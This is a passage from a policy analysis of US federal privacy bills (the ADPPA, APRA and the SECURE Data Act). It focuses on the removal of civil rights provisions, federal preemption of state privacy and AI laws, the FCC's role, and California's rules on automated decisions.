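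The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law went further and withdrew its support. Its managing attorney, David Brody, had earlier praised APRA's algorithm opt-out and its limits on forced arbitration in *House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Issues Testimony From Lawyers' Committee*. In *Lawyers' Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act*, the group urged Congress to vote against the bill unless the sponsors restored the civil rights provisions and closed what it called privacy loopholes. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also called for opposition, according to Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder*. Advertisers opposed the same draft, expecting it to damage their business, so the civil rights dispute was only one of the pressures on the bill when the committee cancelled the markup on June 27.

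OTI took a middle position. It signed a joint letter, announced in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Civil Society Organizations Urge Markup Delay for Privacy Bill*, that asked for the markup to be delayed and for the civil rights provisions to be restored to the new draft. This was consistent with Trivedi's testimony six weeks earlier, in which he had called such provisions a necessary pillar.

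The deletion also exposed an ambiguity in Trivedi's argument about AI. In his written testimony, he describes the baseline that AI regulation needs as a comprehensive privacy and data security law, and the June draft was still such a law. But the draft no longer contained the rules that dealt most directly with automated decisions. It would even have made bias testing harder to justify, because companies could no longer cite the bill's assessment duty as a reason to collect demographic data.

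Supporters have since tried to pass such rules separately. In late 2025 Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* in the House. The bill would ban discrimination and require evaluations before deployment and impact assessments afterward.

State privacy laws offer only partial substitutes. Most of the nearly two dozen comprehensive laws forbid companies from processing personal data in ways that violate existing discrimination law, which adds a penalty but no new prohibition. At least two, passed by Maryland and Minnesota in 2024, list protected traits much as the ADPPA did but cover only "unlawful" discrimination. Most state laws also let people opt out of automated profiling for major decisions such as loans and housing, but several apply this right only when no human takes part.

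## Whether federal law should override state law

APRA would have displaced most of the state laws that now partly substitute for its lost civil rights rules. This effect, known as preemption, is one of the main reasons Congress has not passed a privacy law.

A federal privacy law can be a floor or a ceiling for the states. Suppose it gives companies 45 days to delete a person's data on request, while one state gives them 15. If the federal law is a floor, companies must still meet the state's 15-day deadline. If it is a ceiling, the state deadline is void and the state cannot set a new one. Real bills are usually less clear-cut because they list exceptions and courts have to decide which state laws the preemption clause covers.

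Federal preemption could now displace more state laws than when Trivedi testified. In June 2026, Fitzgerald listed 22 comprehensive state laws, up from Parker's count of 19. Counts vary partly because some include Florida, whose law applies mainly to very large technology companies.

### The bargain in the ADPPA and APRA

Both bills would have set a ceiling on state privacy law, with many exceptions. They would have displaced state laws "covered by the provisions" of the federal act, including most of what comprehensive state privacy laws contain. States would have kept their general consumer protection and civil rights laws, employee and student privacy rules, breach notification laws, and most contract and tort claims.

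The ADPPA also named some state laws that it would not override. One was Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which lets people sue companies that collect fingerprints or face scans without consent. Another was the part of California's privacy law that lets residents sue after a data breach. The ADPPA would also have let California's privacy agency enforce it.

APRA would have displaced BIPA's rules but let Illinois residents recover BIPA's fixed damages through a federal lawsuit. It would also have left state health privacy laws in place. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the bill preserved more than a dozen state privacy laws and would still leave companies with a patchwork of rules.

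In return for preemption, consumer groups and many Democrats got a private right of action, which lets individuals sue. Fitzgerald, in *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, describes this right as a heavily negotiated compromise that offered court orders and actual damages, or compensation for provable losses.

The limit to actual damages was a response to a complaint about BIPA, which lets people recover $1,000 or $5,000 for a violation without proving a loss. Parker told the senators that 88 percent of BIPA lawsuits concerned biometric time clocks and that some of his members no longer sold their products in Illinois. The limit would discourage such suits, but also many justified ones. For example, someone whose location history a company has sold may be unable to prove any loss.

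The ADPPA restricted lawsuits further. Individuals could have sued only under listed sections, starting two years after the law took effect, and only after notifying the FTC and their state attorney general. The list included the rule on sensitive data but left out section 101, the general minimization rule. If an AI developer had trained a model on ordinary chat logs without a permitted purpose, its users could not have sued under section 101, and only public officials could have enforced it.

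APRA dropped the two-year wait and prevented companies from forcing the most serious claims into arbitration. In its April 2024 statement, the Open Technology Institute said the changes to lawsuits and preemption needed "close evaluation" but did not say whether the trade was a good one.

### Trivedi on the states and the FCC

Trivedi has not clearly said whether a federal law should allow states to set stricter rules. His written testimony calls for a common national standard but does not mention preemption. At the hearing, he told Hickenlooper that such a standard would set "equal protections for all Americans" and uniform expectations for companies. According to Hendrix's transcript, he added that "state patchworks" forced companies to build complicated compliance programs, which he thought were especially burdensome for smaller companies.

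These remarks support different answers. Trivedi used the word "baseline" in his argument about AI, and in privacy debates that usually means a floor that states can exceed. But uniform expectations for companies require something close to a ceiling, because under a floor a company with customers in Maryland would still have to follow Maryland's stricter rules. Parker asked the same senators for "strong state and local preemption", and Trivedi neither supported nor opposed him. Trivedi did call APRA very promising, which suggests he could accept some preemption as part of a strong law.

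The preemption concern Trivedi raised was about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). APRA would have removed much of the FCC's authority over the privacy practices of phone and internet companies, leaving the FTC as the main federal enforcer. Trivedi wanted the FCC to remain a "cop on the beat" for internet providers because it had long experience in this area and had just shown it could act. About a week earlier, it had fined the largest wireless carriers nearly $200 million in total for sharing access to customers' locations.

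The concern is reasonable, because carriers can track the approximate location of almost every phone and the FTC has traditionally lacked authority over their phone services. It also separates Trivedi from Blackburn, who wanted one set of rules for the whole internet and a single regulator. Trivedi wanted common rules but would accept more than one enforcement agency.

### The case for a floor

The most damaging objections to the ADPPA in 2022 came from California. State officials, including Governor Gavin Newsom and the privacy agency, argued that the bill would replace a stronger state law that voters had expanded by ballot measure in 2020. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, agreed that the bill did not guarantee the same protections.

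APRA met similar resistance. Attorneys general from 15 states asked Congress to remove its preemption clause, according to Biometric Update's *AG coalition tells feds to keep its hands off state-level privacy laws*. The EFF, a digital rights group, quoted a letter in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted the federal standard to be a baseline and "not a ceiling". The EFF warned that the bill would displace stronger state laws, including Colorado's AI law. The coalition letter *Local, State, and National Advocacy Concerns with APRA’s Approach to Preemption* (June 2024) also opposed the clause but acknowledged that the bill contained significant protections against discrimination.

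Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, called the ADPPA's trade a "Faustian bargain" in 2022. In a later essay on his TeachPrivacy blog, he concedes that most comprehensive state laws are weak and often copied from one another. He still opposes preemption because states can improve their laws, and some have begun to, while Congress rarely updates its own. He cites the federal laws on student records and electronic surveillance, which date from 1974 and 1986.

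The argument against overriding state law is strong for AI. The ADPPA was not designed for agents that remember a user's medical appointments and share them with other services. If the bill had passed in 2022, states would have had little room to add rules for such products, and people would have had to wait for Congress or the FTC to act.

### The case for one national rule

Business groups emphasize cost. TechNet warned that separate privacy laws in all 50 states would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including $200 billion for small businesses. The figures come from a 2022 estimate by ITIF, the think tank that also criticizes strict minimization rules. They probably overstate the cost if state laws remain similar. Most current laws share a framework first proposed in Washington State, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work needed to comply with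 another.

Breach notification shows more clearly what happens when Congress leaves a subject to the states. Lee told the senators that it took from 2003 to 2018 for every state to pass a breach law, and that the laws all differ in what triggers a notice and what it must contain. The state laws gave people protection that Congress had not provided, but how much people learn about a breach still depends on where they live.

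Fitzgerald replies that a good federal law would prevent a patchwork of state laws even if it let states add protections, because they would see little need to. She points to older federal privacy laws on subjects such as video rentals and drivers' records, which let states go further and did not lead to many state laws. One law on her list, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, fits her argument less well because it bars states from regulating several specific subjects. But if her prediction is right, businesses would lose little by accepting a federal law that sets only minimum protections.

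Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution took a middle position in 2022, urging negotiators to accept the ADPPA's compromise. Only five states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time, so most Americans stood to gain protection and relatively few stood to lose any. Now that there are 22 such laws, the compromise is less attractive unless the federal rules are clearly stronger than the state rules they replace.

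### The SECURE Data Act

The SECURE Data Act offers states and consumers a much worse bargain. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on April 21, 2026 with eight Republican cosponsors. It closely resembles the narrower state laws, such as Kentucky's and Tennessee's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*.

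The bill's minimization rule limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company has disclosed. The ADPPA judged necessity mainly by the product a person had requested. Under this bill, a company could disclose "developing artificial intelligence" as a purpose and then collect whatever that purpose reasonably required. The bill also has an exception for internal research to develop and improve products. It requires consent for sensitive data, which brings back the approach Trivedi told the Senate was broken.

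The bill's civil rights clause forbids companies from processing personal data in ways that violate existing civil rights law. The bill lacks the ADPPA's separate ban on discrimination and does not require companies to assess their algorithms. People could opt out of profiling only when it is used in a "solely automated" decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Fitzgerald notes that 19 of the 22 state laws require some form of data protection assessment, so the bill would remove that requirement in those states.

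Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the bill. Before suing, they would have to give a company written notice and 45 days to correct the violation. A company that had secretly sold location data could stop, promise not to do it again and avoid a penalty. The bill keeps preemption but drops individuals' right to sue, which consumer groups had received in return.

The preemption clause is also broader than the earlier ones. It would displace any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". Fitzgerald, citing a Congressional Research Service report, notes that the Supreme Court has called similar wording in other statutes "deliberately expansive". The state laws she lists as at risk include data breach laws in all 50 states, robocall laws and bans on sharing intimate images without consent. Solove thinks the clause could reach thousands of laws.

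These are opponents' estimates of the bill's possible reach, and courts might read it much more narrowly. In cases about employee benefits, the Supreme Court has refused to read "relate to" literally, because a literal reading would have almost no limit. FPF also points out that preemption would not be automatic, since courts would have to decide challenges to individual state laws. But states might hesitate to enforce their laws while those cases were pending.

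Trivedi's concern about the FCC also applies to this bill, which covers phone and internet carriers. Fitzgerald says the bill would eliminate both a federal ban on unreasonable discrimination by carriers and the FCC's rules against discrimination in broadband access. Neither Trivedi nor OTI appears to have taken a public position on the bill.

Supporters of the SECURE Data Act see its resemblance to state law as a strength. Johnson, writing for ITIF, describes the shared provisions as a bipartisan consensus among states. The *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* says that more than 2,500 state lawmakers from both parties have supported this approach. Fitzgerald attributes the similarity to lobbying by technology companies, which she says promoted a weak Virginia law as a model for other states. Both accounts may be partly true, but even if states did agree on minimum rules,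 that would not show that they wanted to give up the power to set stricter ones.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements, while Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, framed the choice as one about competition with China, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Fitzgerald, testifying for EPIC, argued that the bill would be worse than no federal law. EPIC had supported the ADPPA and APRA despite disagreeing with their preemption provisions, because it considered their rules largely stronger than existing state law. EPIC believes the SECURE Data Act combines weaker rules with broader preemption.

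That judgment is convincing for people in states like Maryland, which has strict data minimization rules and bans the sale of sensitive data. It is less convincing for people in the 28 states without a comprehensive law, who would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data. But they might also lose protection under narrower state laws, and their legislatures could no longer pass a better law.

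Some moderates were more welcoming. Ruth Whittaker of Third Way, a center-left think tank, praised the effort to end the patchwork but said in *Third Way Statement on SECURE Data Act* that the bill "doesn't finish the job". Kerry, who had favored the 2022 compromise, was more critical, saying in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round* (2026) that the draft departs significantly from earlier bipartisan efforts and makes agreement harder.

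LegiScan's bill-tracking page *SECURE Data Act* (2026) listed no formal action between the bill's referral to two House committees in April and the end of August. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

### What the bills would do to California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency completed rules in 2025 for software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in important decisions about housing, lending, jobs, education and healthcare. From January 2027, companies already using such software must notify people and explain its use on request. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions. One exception is for companies that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can change the decision.

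Suppose a large property company uses its own software to rank rental applicants, and an employee approves the top names without looking at their files. California's rules apply because the employee exercises no real judgment.

The ADPPA would probably have displaced these rules for rental applicants, since it had its own section on algorithms. Applicants would have lost the notice and the opt-out but gained a federal ban on discrimination that they could enforce in court, and the company would have had to evaluate its software before using it. Whether that is an improvement depends on the applicant. An opt-out helps someone who suspects the software will misjudge them, while an evaluation might catch a flaw that no individual applicant could see.

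APRA's April 2024 draft would have replaced California's opt-out with a similar federal one. The federal opt-out would have been broader in one respect, because it applied even where software only supported a human decision. The June draft removed the federal opt-out but kept the general preemption clause. California could have argued that its rules were no longer "covered" by a bill that did not address automated decisions. The company could have answered that the rules still governed the use of personal data, which the bill did cover. If the company had won, applicants would have had neither a state opt-out nor a federal one.

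The SECURE Data Act would very likely displace California's rules for these applicants, because the Act has its own opt-out from automated profiling. Fitzgerald's list of laws at risk includes the California rules. But the federal opt-out might not help the applicants, since the company could argue that the decision was not "solely automated" because an employee had approved it.

The bill may also leave a gap for smaller companies. It generally covers companies with more than $25 million in revenue and data on at least 200,000 people a year. Its preemption clause has no matching size limit, so a court could hold that California's rules no longer applied to a smaller property company, even though the federal rules did not cover it.

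The ADPPA and APRA left hiring data to the states, so California's rules for hiring software would probably have survived. The SECURE Data Act also excludes people acting in an employment context. FPF therefore thinks California's privacy law could be difficult to preempt fully, although the "relates to" clause would let employers argue that it is preempted.

### Displacing state AI law

TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, has proposed that a federal privacy law also displace state AI rules. This would settle arguments over whether rules like California's count as privacy law or AI law, and companies would not have to follow a state's AI rules after Congress had displaced the state's privacy rules on the same software.

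But it would also extend preemption well beyond the subject of the federal law. A state might require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or to report serious accidents, and a privacy statute that preempted these duties would not replace them. The proposal fits poorly with Trivedi's argument that a privacy baseline supports AI regulation, because if Congress removed state AI rules without writing its own, the baseline would have less regulation to support.

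Congress has also considered preempting state AI law directly. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to look for other ways to limit them. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The administration needs a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, action by an agency that Congress has authorized to override state law, or a new statute.

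The FCC has explored whether it has the authority to preempt state AI regulations, raising the idea in a proceeding about barriers to building wireless networks. EPIC filed comments against the proposal in January 2026. The legal basis looks weak, because Congress gave the FCC power over communications services and most state AI laws regulate something else. In 2024, less than two years before the FCC considered using its authority against state AI rules, Trivedi wanted to protect that authority so that the agency could keep enforcing privacy rules.
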